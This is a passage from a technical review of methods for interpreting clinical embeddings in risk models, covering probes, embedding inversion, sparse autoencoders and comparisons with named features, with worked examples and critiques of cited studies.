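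Another way to check a probe is to move an embedding along the probe's direction. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to write the abstract of a clinical trial from its embedding alone. They then used linear classifiers to find directions for the participants' age and sex. Moving an embedding along one of these directions changed the generated abstract. This is better evidence than a probe score, because it shows that the direction also affects the output of a second model that takes the whole embedding as input. But they trained that model to describe embeddings, and a readmission model, which has a different task, may not use the same direction.

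### Testing whether the model used a concept

If the downstream model is a logistic regression with weights $w$, a developer can calculate how much a direction matters. Let $u$ be the direction, scaled to a length of one, and $\mu$ the average embedding. Setting the patient to the average along that direction gives

$$z'=z-\bigl[u\cdot(z-\mu)\bigr]\,u$$

and changes the score by

$$-(w\cdot u)\,\bigl[u\cdot(z-\mu)\bigr]$$

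If $u$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $w$ = (0.8, −0.6), then $w\cdot u$ is zero, so removing the concept changes nobody's score, however accurate the probe is. For trees or a neural network, the developer has to run the model again on $z'$. The developer also needs to compare the result with the effect of removing random directions, since almost any change to an embedding moves the score a little.

The probe's direction can be the wrong one to remove. Suppose the first dimension is missed doses plus the length of the note, the second is the length alone, and both average zero. A patient with 1 for missed doses and 2 for length is at (3, 2). The probe calculates missed doses by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1) divided by √2. A risk model whose score is just the second dimension gives this patient a 2. Removing the probe's direction moves the patient to (2.5, 2.5)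 and raises the score to 2.5, which wrongly suggests that the score depends on missed doses. Replacing the sentence about missed doses with another of the same length would instead move the patient to (2, 2) and leave the score at 2.

A safer way to find the direction is to encode many notes with and without the sentence and average the differences. This requires access to the encoder, and it still doesn't fully isolate the concept. Superposition makes the directions of different concepts overlap, so removing one concept also removes part of others. Developers face the same problem when they remove an unwanted signal this way, such as the site where a scan was made.

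### Rebuilding the text

Embedding inversion, which means recovering the original text from an embedding, gives vivid evidence of what the embedding contains. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested an inversion method called vec2text on three encoders. One network produces a draft of the text from the embedding. The software encodes the draft, and a second network compares the two embeddings and revises the text, up to five times. An attacker must be able to send text to the encoder but does not need its weights.

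The table shows how often the method recovered a prompt exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. Each figure comes from 800 prompts of 60 to 80 characters.

| Encoder | Health-related prompts (%) | General prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 14.8 | 11.1 |
| mistral-embed | 31.6 | 18.5 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 47.4 | 24.5 |

The health-related prompts are short requests, not clinical notes. Many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may make them easier to guess. Longer texts are harder to reconstruct. Ondov and colleagues used trial abstracts averaging 304 tokens. They judged each reconstruction by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's, which averaged 0.87 for their model and 0.70 for the published version of vec2text. A score of 0.87 suggests the right topic, but an abstract with the wrong dose or the wrong number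 of deaths could have much the same embedding.

Attackers also need less preparation than they used to. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a recent method, Zero2Text, that needs only the ability to query the encoder, without training or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A hospital should therefore protect the embedding of a note as carefully as the note itself.

Recovering text from an embedding by inversion does not explain a prediction, because inversion does not use the downstream model. If a hospital gave the same embedding to a readmission model and a mortality model, inversion would recover the same text for both, even if every weight in both models were zero.

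In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) describe a privacy method that finds roughly which dimensions of an embedding store a concept. They take sentences that mention a sensitive concept, such as a symptom, and make copies without the words for it. They then train a classifier to tell the originals from the copies, along with a mask that gives each dimension a value from 0 to 1. A penalty pushes most of these values towards zero, leaving the dimensions the classifier needs. Adding more noise to those dimensions hid the concepts better than adding noise equally to all dimensions, and it harmed other tasks less.

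Concepts are therefore spread unevenly over the dimensions. A dimension with a mask value near zero may still carry the concept, because when two dimensions carry the same information, dropping one of them lowers the penalty. The mask also does not show which dimensions a risk model relies on.

### Naming dimensions of a speech embedding

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias From Spontaneous Speech*, started from the prediction instead and tried to name the dimensions that contributed most to it. They used recordings of up to 30 seconds from 1,189 people describing a picture, of whom 703 were healthy, 81 had mild cognitive impairment and 405 had Alzheimer's disease. The best of 18 encoders was Whisper-medium, a speech recognition model, which turned each recording into 1,024 numbers. A small neural network used these numbers, age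 and sex to sort people into the three groups. Its AUROC was 0.802 and its accuracy 73 percent, compared with 59 percent for calling everyone healthy.

Li and colleagues used SHAP to find the five dimensions that contributed most to predicting each group. For each dimension, they fitted a linear regression on named measures of voice and language. The top dimensions for Alzheimer's disease rose with jitter and shimmer, which are small irregularities in the pitch and loudness of a voice. Those for healthy people rose with the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which is higher in clearer voices. These relationships fit earlier findings on speech in dementia, and Li and colleagues conclude that the embeddings are partially interpretable.

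The published results give the direction, size and statistical significance of each relationship. They do not give $R^2$, the share of a dimension's variation that the named measures account for. Significance is a poor substitute, because it depends on the number of people as well as the strength of the relationship. For a single measure with correlation $r$ in $n$ people, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

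With 1,189 people, a correlation of 0.06 between a measure and an embedding dimension gives a $t$ of about 2.07, which passes the usual 5 percent significance threshold. But the measure would account for only 0.36 percent of the dimension's variation. A correlation of 0.1 would be highly significant and account for 1 percent.

The two sets of named measures contain 197 variables. Even if none of them were related to a dimension, a regression on 1,189 people would have an expected $R^2$ of about 17 percent from fitting noise. The developer should therefore calculate $R^2$ on people whose data were not used to fit the regression.

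Even with a high $R^2$, the prediction could depend mostly on the part of the dimension that the named measures don't explain. This is easy to check in a linear model. Suppose a dimension is 0.8 above average for one speaker, the named measures predict 0.2 of that, and the weight is 0.5. The dimension then contributes 0.40 to the score, and the named measures explain only 0.10 of it. There is some reason to expect a large unexplained part in this study, because classifiers that used the traditional measures directly did significantly worse than those that used the best embeddings.

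### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probes can only find concepts that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in three steps:

$$a=W_{\text{enc}}\,z+b_{\text{enc}}$$

$$s=\text{TopK}(a)$$

$$\hat z=W_{\text{dec}}\,s+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation scores every feature in the dictionary. The second keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The third multiplies each active feature's direction by its score and adds the results to rebuild the embedding. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the error $\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2$.

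In the earlier example, which embedded three diseases in two dimensions, the directions were (1, 0) for sickle cell disease, (−0.5, 0.87) for cystic fibrosis and (−0.5, −0.87) for Parkinson's disease. Suppose the autoencoder has learned these directions, with constants of zero and $K$ = 1. A patient with cystic fibrosis gets scores of −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Keeping only the highest score leaves 0, 1 and 0, from which the autoencoder rebuilds (−0.5, 0.87) exactly. A logistic regression can now give each disease its own weight, which was impossible with the two original numbers.

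A patient with both sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis is at (0.5, 0.87) and scores 0.5, 0.5 and −1. With $K$ = 1, the autoencoder keeps one disease and loses the other. With $K$ = 2, it keeps both at half strength, so the rebuilt embedding is only half as long as the original. A real dictionary has thousands of features and a larger $K$, but rare combinations of diseases can still be a problem.

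When the downstream model is linear, the autoencoder also divides up its score. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, then

$$w\cdot z=w\cdot b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i s_i\,(w\cdot d_i)+w\cdot(z-\hat z)$$

Each term in the sum except the last is one feature's contribution. The last term is the contribution from the part of the embedding that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Suppose the embedding of the readmission patient's note adds 0.45 to her score. A feature for missed medicines might supply 0.20 of this, one for living alone 0.10, and other features 0.05. The remaining 0.10 would be unexplained. This remainder can be large even when the reconstruction is good, because the downstream model may depend heavily on the small part of the embedding that is missing.

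Training does not give the features names, so researchers have to name them afterward. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a common way to do this in *Glyph*. They give a language model the records of 20 patients in whom a feature is strongly active and 20 in whom it is near zero, and ask it to describe what distinguishes the first group. To check the description, they mix 20 patients with the feature active and 20 with it inactive, all from a separate test set, and have the language model sort them using only the description. The description passes if the model sorts at least 75 percent of the patients correctly.

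Random sorting would pass only about twice in a thousand tries, so a pass is rarely luck. But the test is lenient, because the language model is told that exactly half of the patients belong to the group, and the other half barely activate the feature. The name "liver disease" could pass even if the feature responds only to advanced cirrhosis. Holland and colleagues suggest also comparing patients who activate the feature with similar patients who don't, which would be a much harder test.

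### Disease markers from CT embeddings

Holland and colleagues trained three autoencoders on data from 14,652 Stanford patients who had abdominal CT scans. The first took embeddings of the scans, the second embeddings of the radiologists' reports, and the third embeddings of laboratory results. Each had a dictionary of 8,192 features, with 40 active at a time. Together they produced 4,285 usable features: 3,315 from reports, 627 from laboratory results and 343 from images.

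The researchers tested every feature against 141 diseases that patients developed one to four years after the scan. That made 604,185 pairs, so they set a very strict threshold for significance. They found 4,463 associations with higher risk, involving 397 features, which they call high-risk concepts. They then applied the same frozen autoencoders to patients elsewhere:

| Test patients | Associations that replicated (%) |
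|---|---|
| 3,667 other patients at the same hospital | 69.3 |
| 17,224 patients at a community hospital | 74.3 |
| 6,085 patients at the Mayo Clinic (images and reports only) | 54.7 |

Results were better at the community hospital than on Stanford's own test set, probably because the hospital had more patients. These are good results for features that nobody designed. Diagnosis codes put through the same procedure replicated less often than these features at the first two sites.

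At Stanford, 88.6 percent of the high-risk concepts from reports passed the naming test, but only 52.5 percent of those from images did. Some of the concepts that failed still have a visible meaning. For example, radiologists who looked at scans with high values of one unnamed feature, I76, saw severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel, which the written reports did not consistently mention.

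Whether a feature had a clear name had little to do with whether its associations replicated. R64, which the language model labelled as metastatic disease, had 32 associations at Stanford, but none replicated at the Mayo Clinic, perhaps because doctors there code diagnoses differently. I87 had 96 associations, and 76 percent of them replicated there, although nobody has worked out what it represents beyond a pattern around the liver and bile ducts.

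The researchers predicted the 141 diseases from the dense embeddings and then from the sparse features to test how much predictive information survived. The average AUROC stayed at 0.73 for images and fell from 0.73 to 0.71 for laboratory results. It fell most for reports, whose features were the easiest to name, from 0.72 to 0.63. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the report features lost about two fifths of the embedding's advantage over chance, even though the autoencoder reproduced more than 90 percent of the variation in the embeddings.

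### Retraining the autoencoder

Even if a feature picks out similar patients at another hospital, a second training run may not find the same feature. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, tested this on FlatASCEND, a small model that reads coded events such as a high troponin result. They rewrote its 384 internal numbers as 3,072 sparse features, with 16 active at a time, and repeated the training from three random starts. In one of the middle layers, only 21 percent of features had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.7) in every run. In the input layer, where many features stand for a single code, 42 percent did.

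A feature with no match in another run may still be meaningful. One run might produce a feature for heart failure, while another splits it by whether the patient also has kidney disease. Both would describe the same embeddings. A research group can keep features consistent by freezing one dictionary and sharing it, as Holland and colleagues did, so that I87 refers to the same computation everywhere. But an explanation still depends on which dictionary is used, because training one from a different random start could give a patient a different list of reasons for the same score.

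Sainsbury and colleagues also compared dense numbers, sparse features and simple counts of each code as inputs for predicting death. With data from intensive care patients' whole stays in the MIMIC-IV dataset, the sparse features had a higher AUROC than the dense numbers (0.997 versus 0.975). But a whole stay includes events shortly before death, such as a switch to comfort care, that reveal the outcome. The table shows the AUROC with early data only, alongside the figures from the CT study.

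| Study and data | Dense | Sparse | Code counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sainsbury and colleagues, MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.864 |
| Sainsbury and colleagues, eICU, first 48 hours | 0.880 | 0.871 | 0.827 |
| Sainsbury and colleagues, INSPECT outpatients, first year | 0.800 | 0.697 | 0.785 |
| Holland and colleagues, CT images | 0.73 | 0.73 | |
| Holland and colleagues, laboratory results | 0.73 | 0.71 | |
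| Holland and colleagues, radiology reports | 0.72 | 0.63 | |

In both studies, using sparse features usually reduced accuracy, by amounts that varied widely. On MIMIC-IV, sparse features did worse than code counts, which already have names, so a hospital that chose sparse features over code counts there would lose accuracy and have less reliable names. The INSPECT results are similar but are based on only 41 deaths.

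The FlatASCEND study also went further than association and changed the features themselves. Warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, raises a laboratory value called INR, and the patient histories that FlatASCEND generates partly reproduce this effect. The researchers switched off or weakened features that respond to high INR and measured how the effect changed. Replacing the model's internal numbers $h$ with the autoencoder's reconstruction would have added a lot of error, so in three of the four experiments they subtracted only the feature's own part:

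$$h'=h-s_i\,d_i$$

In three of the four experiments, the change was 1.8 to 3.1 times as large as the average change from switching off random sets of features, but none of the results was significant because random sets sometimes produced changes just as large. The experiments also had little power, because with 20 random sets, luck alone would produce a result more extreme than all of them one time in 21, and some experiments had only ten sets. The results therefore neither confirm nor rule out that the model uses these features as their names suggest. The experiments also concerned generated histories, so even significant results would not show what drives the mortality predictions.

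### Ten features for a medical image

An imaging study seems more encouraging about accuracy. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI slices and two encoders, BiomedParse and DINOv3. Ten sparse features retained 87.8 percent of the dense embedding's AUROC for BiomedParse and 82.4 percent for DINOv3.

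These percentages overstate how much performance the ten features kept, because random guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5, would keep about 55 percent. The dense AUROCs were 0.907 and 0.912, so ten features gave roughly 0.80 and 0.75. Measured from 0.5, they kept about 73 and 61 percent of the advantage over guessing. The task was also limited to identifying anatomy in a dataset that excludes diseased patients. A liver fills much of a slice, so a few features may well be enough to detect it. A patient's risk of readmission depends on many small facts, which ten features would be less likely to capture.

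In the naming test, a vision-language model was given five descriptions of a feature and chose one. It chose correctly for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected by chance. The test used only the 100 features that scored best for representing one thing, so the rates for a typical feature are probably lower.

Wesp and colleagues also tested an untrained encoder with random weights as a control. Autoencoders reproduced up to 91.5 percent of the variation in its embeddings, about as much as for the trained encoders, but the autoencoders' features predicted anatomy poorly, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.65. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a dictionary contains clinical concepts.

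### From a research marker to one patient's score

A marker like I87 can be valuable to researchers before anyone understands it, because it gives them a group of patients to study and an association to test in new data. That association isn't enough to explain one patient's risk score. It relates the feature to a disease, and researchers estimate it without using the hospital's risk model, which may give the feature's direction no weight.

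Many associations also reflect a general state of illness. When Holland and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, smoking and other concepts, only 27 percent of the 4,463 associations remained. Ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, lost 54 of its 68 associations. Ascites often results from cirrhosis, so draining the fluid would not remove most of the risk associated with ascites.

They also give an example explanation for a 61-year-old patient whose predicted risk of chronic kidney disease was about 75 percent. The largest contribution came from atherosclerosis. A feature for low albumin raised the predicted risk, while another, for low albumin with acidosis or organ damage, lowered it by more than twice as much, although doctors would not consider acidosis a sign of lower risk. The negative sign may come from overlap with related features, according to the tool's own note. Creatinine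 and BUN caused the same problem among named inputs. None of the ten features listed directly measures kidney function.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate steps to find the concepts a model contains and the concepts it uses. The method first trains a dictionary of features to reproduce the internal numbers of an intensive care model. Each feature covers a few clinical variables over particular stretches of time. The method then freezes the dictionary and trains a separate selector to find the features that matter for each prediction. The selected features alone should give nearly the same prediction as the original model, and removing them should weaken that prediction.

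For four of the five models the researchers tested, replacing the measurements this method ranked highest with the same patient's nearest other values changed predictions more than doing the same with competing methods' top-ranked measurements. Four clinicians found the dictionary plausible. But the selector can choose up to 64 feature-and-time combinations per patient, far more than a doctor could review during a ward round.

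For the readmission patient, a developer could test a feature named "misses doses" by replacing the sentence about missed doses in her note and encoding the note again. If the feature falls and the score drops by about 0.20, the amount the feature was supposed to contribute, her doctor has a reason to act on. If the feature falls but the score stays at −0.71, the name is right and the concept is in her embedding, but it did not raise her risk score.

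## Whether embeddings predict better, and models that keep named inputs

Tracing, probing and sparse autoencoders all begin with a model that already relies on an embedding and try to explain it afterwards. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks developers should avoid getting into that position. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends interpretable models instead. Her argument has three premises:

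- Explanations added to an opaque model afterwards are approximations, so they can misdescribe what the model computed.
- High-stakes decisions need faithful explanations.
- Interpretable models, which people can read directly, are often as accurate as opaque ones.

There is good evidence that explanations can mislead. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers deleted the inputs that an explanation marked as important, and the prediction often stayed the same. With embeddings, even an exact explanation can be useless. For example, a logistic regression can show exactly how much dimension 412 contributed to a prediction, but that dimension has no clear meaning. A developer who follows Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model, by choosing a logistic regression, could therefore gain very little unless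 the inputs are interpretable too.

The need for faithful explanations is partly a value judgement. A patient might reasonably prefer a model that catches more emergencies to one that her doctor can understand. The pneumonia project of the 1990s faced this choice when it gave up its more accurate neural networks. But the choice arises only if embeddings predict better than named features, because otherwise using named features sacrifices no accuracy.

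### Embeddings against counts of codes

Hegselmann and colleagues most directly tested whether embeddings predict better. They compared their main encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general language model adapted to produce embeddings, with CLMBR-T-Base, the specialised encoder trained on Stanford records, and with a model whose inputs all have names. The named inputs are columns for test results and for how often each medical code appears in different periods before the prediction. Each code also counts towards its broader categories, so a code for one type of kidney disease adds to the total for all kidney disease.

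The table shows AUROCs from the final version of the study, with all available labels.

| Data and task | Language model embedding | CLMBR-T-Base | Named counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRSHOT: long stay, readmission, intensive care | 0.797 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| EHRSHOT: laboratory results | 0.842 | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| EHRSHOT: new diagnoses | 0.714 | 0.707 | 0.758 |
| EHRSHOT: chest X-ray findings | 0.722 | 0.713 | 0.686 |
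| EHRSHOT average | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.777 |
| UK Biobank: death | 0.811 | 0.801 | 0.780 |
| UK Biobank: hospital admission | 0.698 | 0.689 | 0.709 |
| UK Biobank: new diagnoses | 0.743 | 0.719 | 0.634 |
| UK Biobank average | 0.751 | 0.736 | 0.708 |

On EHRSHOT, the named counts had a higher average than either embedding, but the lead is too small to mean much. Across the 15 tasks, the counts were significantly better than the language model on three and significantly worse on two. Joining the two embeddings gave the highest average, 0.788, but its confidence interval overlaps with that of the counts. An older encoder, BioClinicalBERT, reached only 0.705. Many of the studies described earlier used encoders of that generation.

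The language model did better on UK Biobank, where it significantly beat the counts on eight of 25 tasks and lost on three. Most of the gap comes from new diagnoses, which are rare in a single year. But the two inputs also went into different models, the embeddings into a logistic regression and the counts into boosted trees. Hegselmann and colleagues suspect that the trees handled such rare outcomes poorly. If so, some of the gap is due to the downstream model rather than the names.

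The use of boosted trees also limits the study as a test of Rudin's claim, because a person cannot directly read a model with thousands of named columns and many interactions. The results support the narrower conclusion that, with coded data and enough labels, a model can keep named inputs without losing accuracy.

The text format may have limited the embedding's performance, because it drops repeated events that the counts keep. This could well matter for readmission, where the number of past admissions is a strong predictor. Longer histories improved the count model, but the embedding did best with a single year of records, and adding dates to the text slightly lowered its average AUROC.

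Named measurements had a much larger lead in a study from two years earlier, *When Raw Data Prevails* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2024). It gave boosted trees 104 measurements from the first 24 hours of intensive care, either as numbers or as an embedding of a text that listed them. The trees predicted death in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.920 from the numbers and 0.856 from Llama 3 embeddings. They predicted stays longer than a week with an AUROC of 0.769 from the numbers and 0.724 from Mistral embeddings. Additional training data also improved predictions from the numbers more than predictions from the embeddings.

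In a second dataset, of 660 patients who had deteriorated on a ward, numeric inputs scored higher than embeddings on average, but for heart failure Llama 3 embeddings scored 0.638 and numeric inputs 0.585. This exception may be luck, because only about 78 of the patients had heart failure and Gao and colleagues reported the best result from several text formats and pooling methods. Their study is also dated, because they took embeddings from chat models not trained for the purpose. The newer encoders of Hegselmann and colleagues performed much closer to named inputs, though on different tasks.

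### Where embeddings help

Embeddings help most when labels are scarce. With eight training patients for each outcome, the language model significantly beat the count-based model on eight of the 15 EHRSHOT tasks and lost on none. With 64, it won on one and lost on two, so the advantage can disappear once a clinic has collected a few dozen cases. On UK Biobank, the advantage was small even with eight patients per outcome: the language model won on two tasks and lost on one.

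With eight patients per outcome, the general encoder beat the specialised one, CLMBR-T-Base, on four EHRSHOT tasks and lost on one, according to the corrected figures in Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*.

Another good reason to use a language model is that it can read unfamiliar codes. On UK Biobank, the language model led CLMBR-T-Base by 0.015. With only the few codes that CLMBR-T-Base recognises, its lead fell to 0.007, so about half of the lead came from reading the other codes. This matters when a model moves between hospitals, but a hospital that trains its own count model can give each local code a column.

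The flexibility costs computing time. CLMBR-T-Base encoded the whole EHRSHOT benchmark in six minutes, while the language model took almost 22 hours.

Neither Hegselmann and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues used clinical notes, although free text is the clearest reason to use an embedding. In the study of suicide among veterans, embeddings of notes did only slightly better than word counts. This result isn't conclusive, because suicide is unusually hard to predict, but it is a reason to try named inputs for notes too. Someone would first have to create those inputs.

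### Asking a note fixed questions

One way to create named inputs is to have a language model answer the same questions about every note. The note of the 74-year-old readmission patient could become three features:

| Feature | Value | Supporting words in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | Yes | "lives alone" |
| Misses doses | Often | "often misses doses" |
| Someone helps with her medicines | Not stated | None |

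The readmission model can now give each answer a weight. With made-up weights of 0.10 for living alone, 0.25 for often missing doses and zero for "not stated", the patient's score rises from −1.16 to −0.81 and her risk from 24 to 31 percent. The embedding of the same note raised her risk to 33 percent. Her doctor can check each answer against the note, and she can dispute any of them. If she moved in with her daughter last month, the hospital can change the answer about living alone to "no", which lowers her risk to 29 percent.

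"Not stated" needs its own value, because it doesn't mean that nobody helps her. Perhaps no one asked. Even "misses doses: often" records what a clinician wrote in her chart, not her behaviour itself, and the entry depends on who asked and how frank she was.

*A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (Patro, Subhadarsani and Badam, 2026) compared extracted facts with an embedding on 101,766 hospital stays of people with diabetes. A language model with 7 billion parameters filled in a form for each note, giving the patient's age group, glucose status, current diabetes drugs and symptoms. The software then returned the answers to the model with an instruction to remove any that it could not support with words from the note. Each symptom became two columns, one for "present" and one for "denied", so that "denies chest pain" would not count as chest pain.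 Boosted trees computed the risk of readmission.

| Inputs | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured columns | 0.648 | 0.584 | 0.624 | 0.108 |
| With embedding | 0.638 | 0.617 | 0.574 | 0.121 |
| With extracted facts | 0.647 | 0.581 | 0.622 | 0.109 |
| With both | 0.638 | 0.667 | 0.516 | 0.098 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better.

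The study cannot show what real notes add, because its notes are synthetic. The original notes are not public, so Patro and colleagues used a program to write a short note for each stay from the structured columns. These notes therefore gave the model almost no new information. Adding the extracted facts barely changed the AUROC, and adding the embedding lowered it slightly.

Patro and colleagues emphasise that the model with both kinds of input caught 178 more readmissions than the model with structured columns alone. It also flagged about 1,940 more patients who were not readmitted. Lowering any model's threshold raises both counts, and the lower AUROC suggests that this model did not rank patients any better. They also call its probabilities the best calibrated, citing its Brier score of 0.098, but giving every patient the average risk of 10.7 percent would have scored about 0.095, which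 is slightly better.

The study is more informative about extraction errors. The researchers tested the language model on 500 notes that mixed Hindi and English. The full method found 40 percent of the symptoms, and 45 percent of the symptoms it reported were correct. It correctly judged whether the patient had or denied a symptom 34 percent of the time. It invented no entities, so requiring a supporting phrase seems to prevent inventions but not misreadings. The notes were deliberately difficult, and a larger model would probably do better. Still, a column named "chest pain: denied" that is usually wrong is worse than an unnamed number, because a doctor will believe it. A hospital should have clinicians check a sample of the extracted answers before it trains a model on them.

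Fixed questions also lose any information they don't cover. If the patient's note added that she could not afford her new tablets, none of the three features would record it. K and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models to predict death in hospital, once from the full text of admission notes and once from the answers to 50 questions about the same patients. All seven did better with the full text. For the largest, Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.874 with the text and 0.857 with the answers.

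The loss looks larger on the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 0.532 to 0.467. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, so this measure is more sensitive to false alarms when the outcome is rare. Some of the loss may come from wrong answers rather than missing questions, and the comparison can't separate the two.

### Adding up the sections of a note

K and colleagues developed a method, CALM, that keeps the full text and restricts how the model can combine it. A language model reads each section of the note separately, and a small classifier for that section turns the result into a contribution $\ell_i$. With $M$ sections and a constant $b$, the score is

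$$z=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell_i+b$$

Each section's contribution to the score depends only on that section's text, so a contribution of 0.3 from "social history" is exact and doesn't have to be estimated afterwards by masking.

On the admission notes, this restriction lowered the AUROC by between 0.006 and 0.016, depending on the language model. Qwen3-8B went from 0.874 to 0.862. Applying CALM to the 50 answers, which gives each answer its own contribution, lowered it to 0.842. On a second dataset, of discharge notes, there was no consistent loss. Training CALM to imitate the unrestricted model as well as to predict the outcomes recovered part of the lost precision. These losses are small, and they support Rudin's claim better than the count models do, because here readers can also see how the model combines its inputs.

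The restriction rules out some medical reasoning. A creatinine of 1.2 may be normal for a muscular young man but a warning sign in a frail 90-year-old, and the model cannot combine the creatinine level with the patient's age and build when they are in different sections. K and colleagues offer a version that adds a term for each pair of sections, but a note with 22 sections has 231 pairs to read.

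Within a section, the language model is as opaque as before. The readmission patient's missed doses and her living alone would probably both appear under "social history" and share one number. In the admission notes, one of the two most influential sections was "allergies", which few doctors would expect to predict death. A reader can't tell why from the section's name, and the reason may have nothing to do with allergies. Short answers are easier to inspect. In the version with 50 questions, a developer can see that the model gave different risks to "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing, and can fix it.

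CALM also has practical drawbacks. The developer has to fine-tune the language model on labelled notes for each outcome, so one frozen embedding can't be reused across tasks. K and colleagues also trained on equal numbers of patients who died and who survived, although only about one in ten died in the test data, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the predicted risks before showing them to anyone.

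### Scoring closeness to named diseases

An embedding can also serve as an intermediate step towards named features. Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026), in *xMICD*, do this for diagnosis codes. They start from an existing embedding of each code and a standard list of disease groups, and choose the most central code in each group as its anchor. They then measure the similarity $s_{ij}$ between each of the patient's codes $i$ and each anchor $j$, rescale the results for each code to run from 0 to 1, and keep the highest value for each group:

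$$r_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}-a_i}{b_i-a_i}\qquad S_j=\max_i r_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the lowest and highest similarities for code $i$, $r_{ij}$ is the rescaled similarity, and $S_j$ is the patient's feature for group $j$.

Suppose there are three groups and a patient has two codes. The table gives invented similarities, with the rescaled values in brackets.

| | Kidney failure | Heart failure | Fractures |
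|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.9 (1) | 0.6 (0.63) | 0.1 (0) |
| Broken wrist | 0.2 (0.14) | 0.1 (0) | 0.8 (1) |
| Patient's features | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |

The downstream model receives one number per disease group instead of 1,024 unnamed dimensions. Vatiwutipong and colleagues tested this on 418,490 emergency visits and on intensive care patients from many hospitals. With 209 or 553 groups, the features predicted outcomes such as hospital admission and death about as well as the embedding they came from, but with 31 groups they did clearly worse. In the intensive care data, which contain only 811 different codes, the plain codes did about as well as the embedding or the group features, so there was little reason to use an embedding.

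The names of these inputs can be misread. The patient in the example scores 0.63 for heart failure, although no doctor has diagnosed it. Vatiwutipong and colleagues warn that a score is neither a probability nor a measure of severity. In one version of their model, which used individual codes as anchors, closeness to the code for a do-not-resuscitate order was among the strongest predictors of death. They regard this as a discovery about critically ill patients. But a chart could list "do not resuscitate" as a reason for high risk in a patient who never signed such an order, and somebody who took it literally could do serious harm.

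Because each feature is a maximum, an extra code can raise a patient's scores but never lower them. Patients at a hospital that records more codes for billing will therefore tend to look closer to every disease. The similarities also still come from an opaque embedding, so a doctor can't find out why it gives kidney disease and heart failure a similarity of 0.6.

### Building new columns from old ones

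Some useful information is already in the named columns but hard for a model to use. Boosted trees, for example, need many splits to approximate the ratio of two laboratory values. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' *MedFeat*, a language model proposes new features of this sort, based on medical knowledge and what the downstream model is likely to miss. The system trains the downstream model with each proposed feature, records which ones failed, and uses SHAP values to guide the next round. Zhang and colleagues report steady improvements over other methods, including when MedFeat was tested on later years of data and when it was developed on intensive care patients and tested on general hospital patients.

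The language model is needed only during development, so the downstream model is the only part of the running system that might be opaque. But the method works on tables, so it would not have found the missed doses in the patient's note. A search over many proposals will also find some that help only by chance, which makes testing on new patients essential.

A readable formula can still have a misleading name, but a doctor can at least read the formula and see what the name leaves out. Patro and colleagues multiply a patient's admissions in the past year by her number of diagnoses and call the result the "Heavy Utilizer Score". A patient with two admissions and six diagnoses and a patient with one admission and 12 diagnoses both score 12. A patient with no admissions scores zero, however often she visits the emergency department.

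### Training a model to ignore formatting

Other researchers keep the dense representation but try to remove irrelevant features from it. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the internal numbers of two clinical encoders. A language model then described each feature from the ten passages that activated it most. Mu and Chen marked a feature for suppression if the language model judged all three times that it reflected formatting or the removal of patients' names and had nothing to do with mortality. They subtracted the marked features from each token's numbers, as in the FlatASCEND experiments, and trained the encoder's later layers on what was left to predict death within 30 days of discharge.

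Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the AUROC rose in five of eight set-ups and fell in three. The largest gain was from 0.832 to 0.858. In that set-up, deleting the unwanted formatting from the notes, without an autoencoder, gave 0.855, but in the other three comparisons deletion lowered the AUROC. Classifiers that used only the sparse features did worse than ordinary fine-tuning every time, consistent with the losses from sparse features in most of the earlier comparisons.

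Mu and Chen also estimate how much each remaining feature contributed to a prediction. On 30 notes, their quick estimate ranked the features in almost the same order as removing them one by one did. A feature for palliative care was among those that raised the predicted risk most, and features for walking independently lowered it, both of which would make sense to a doctor.

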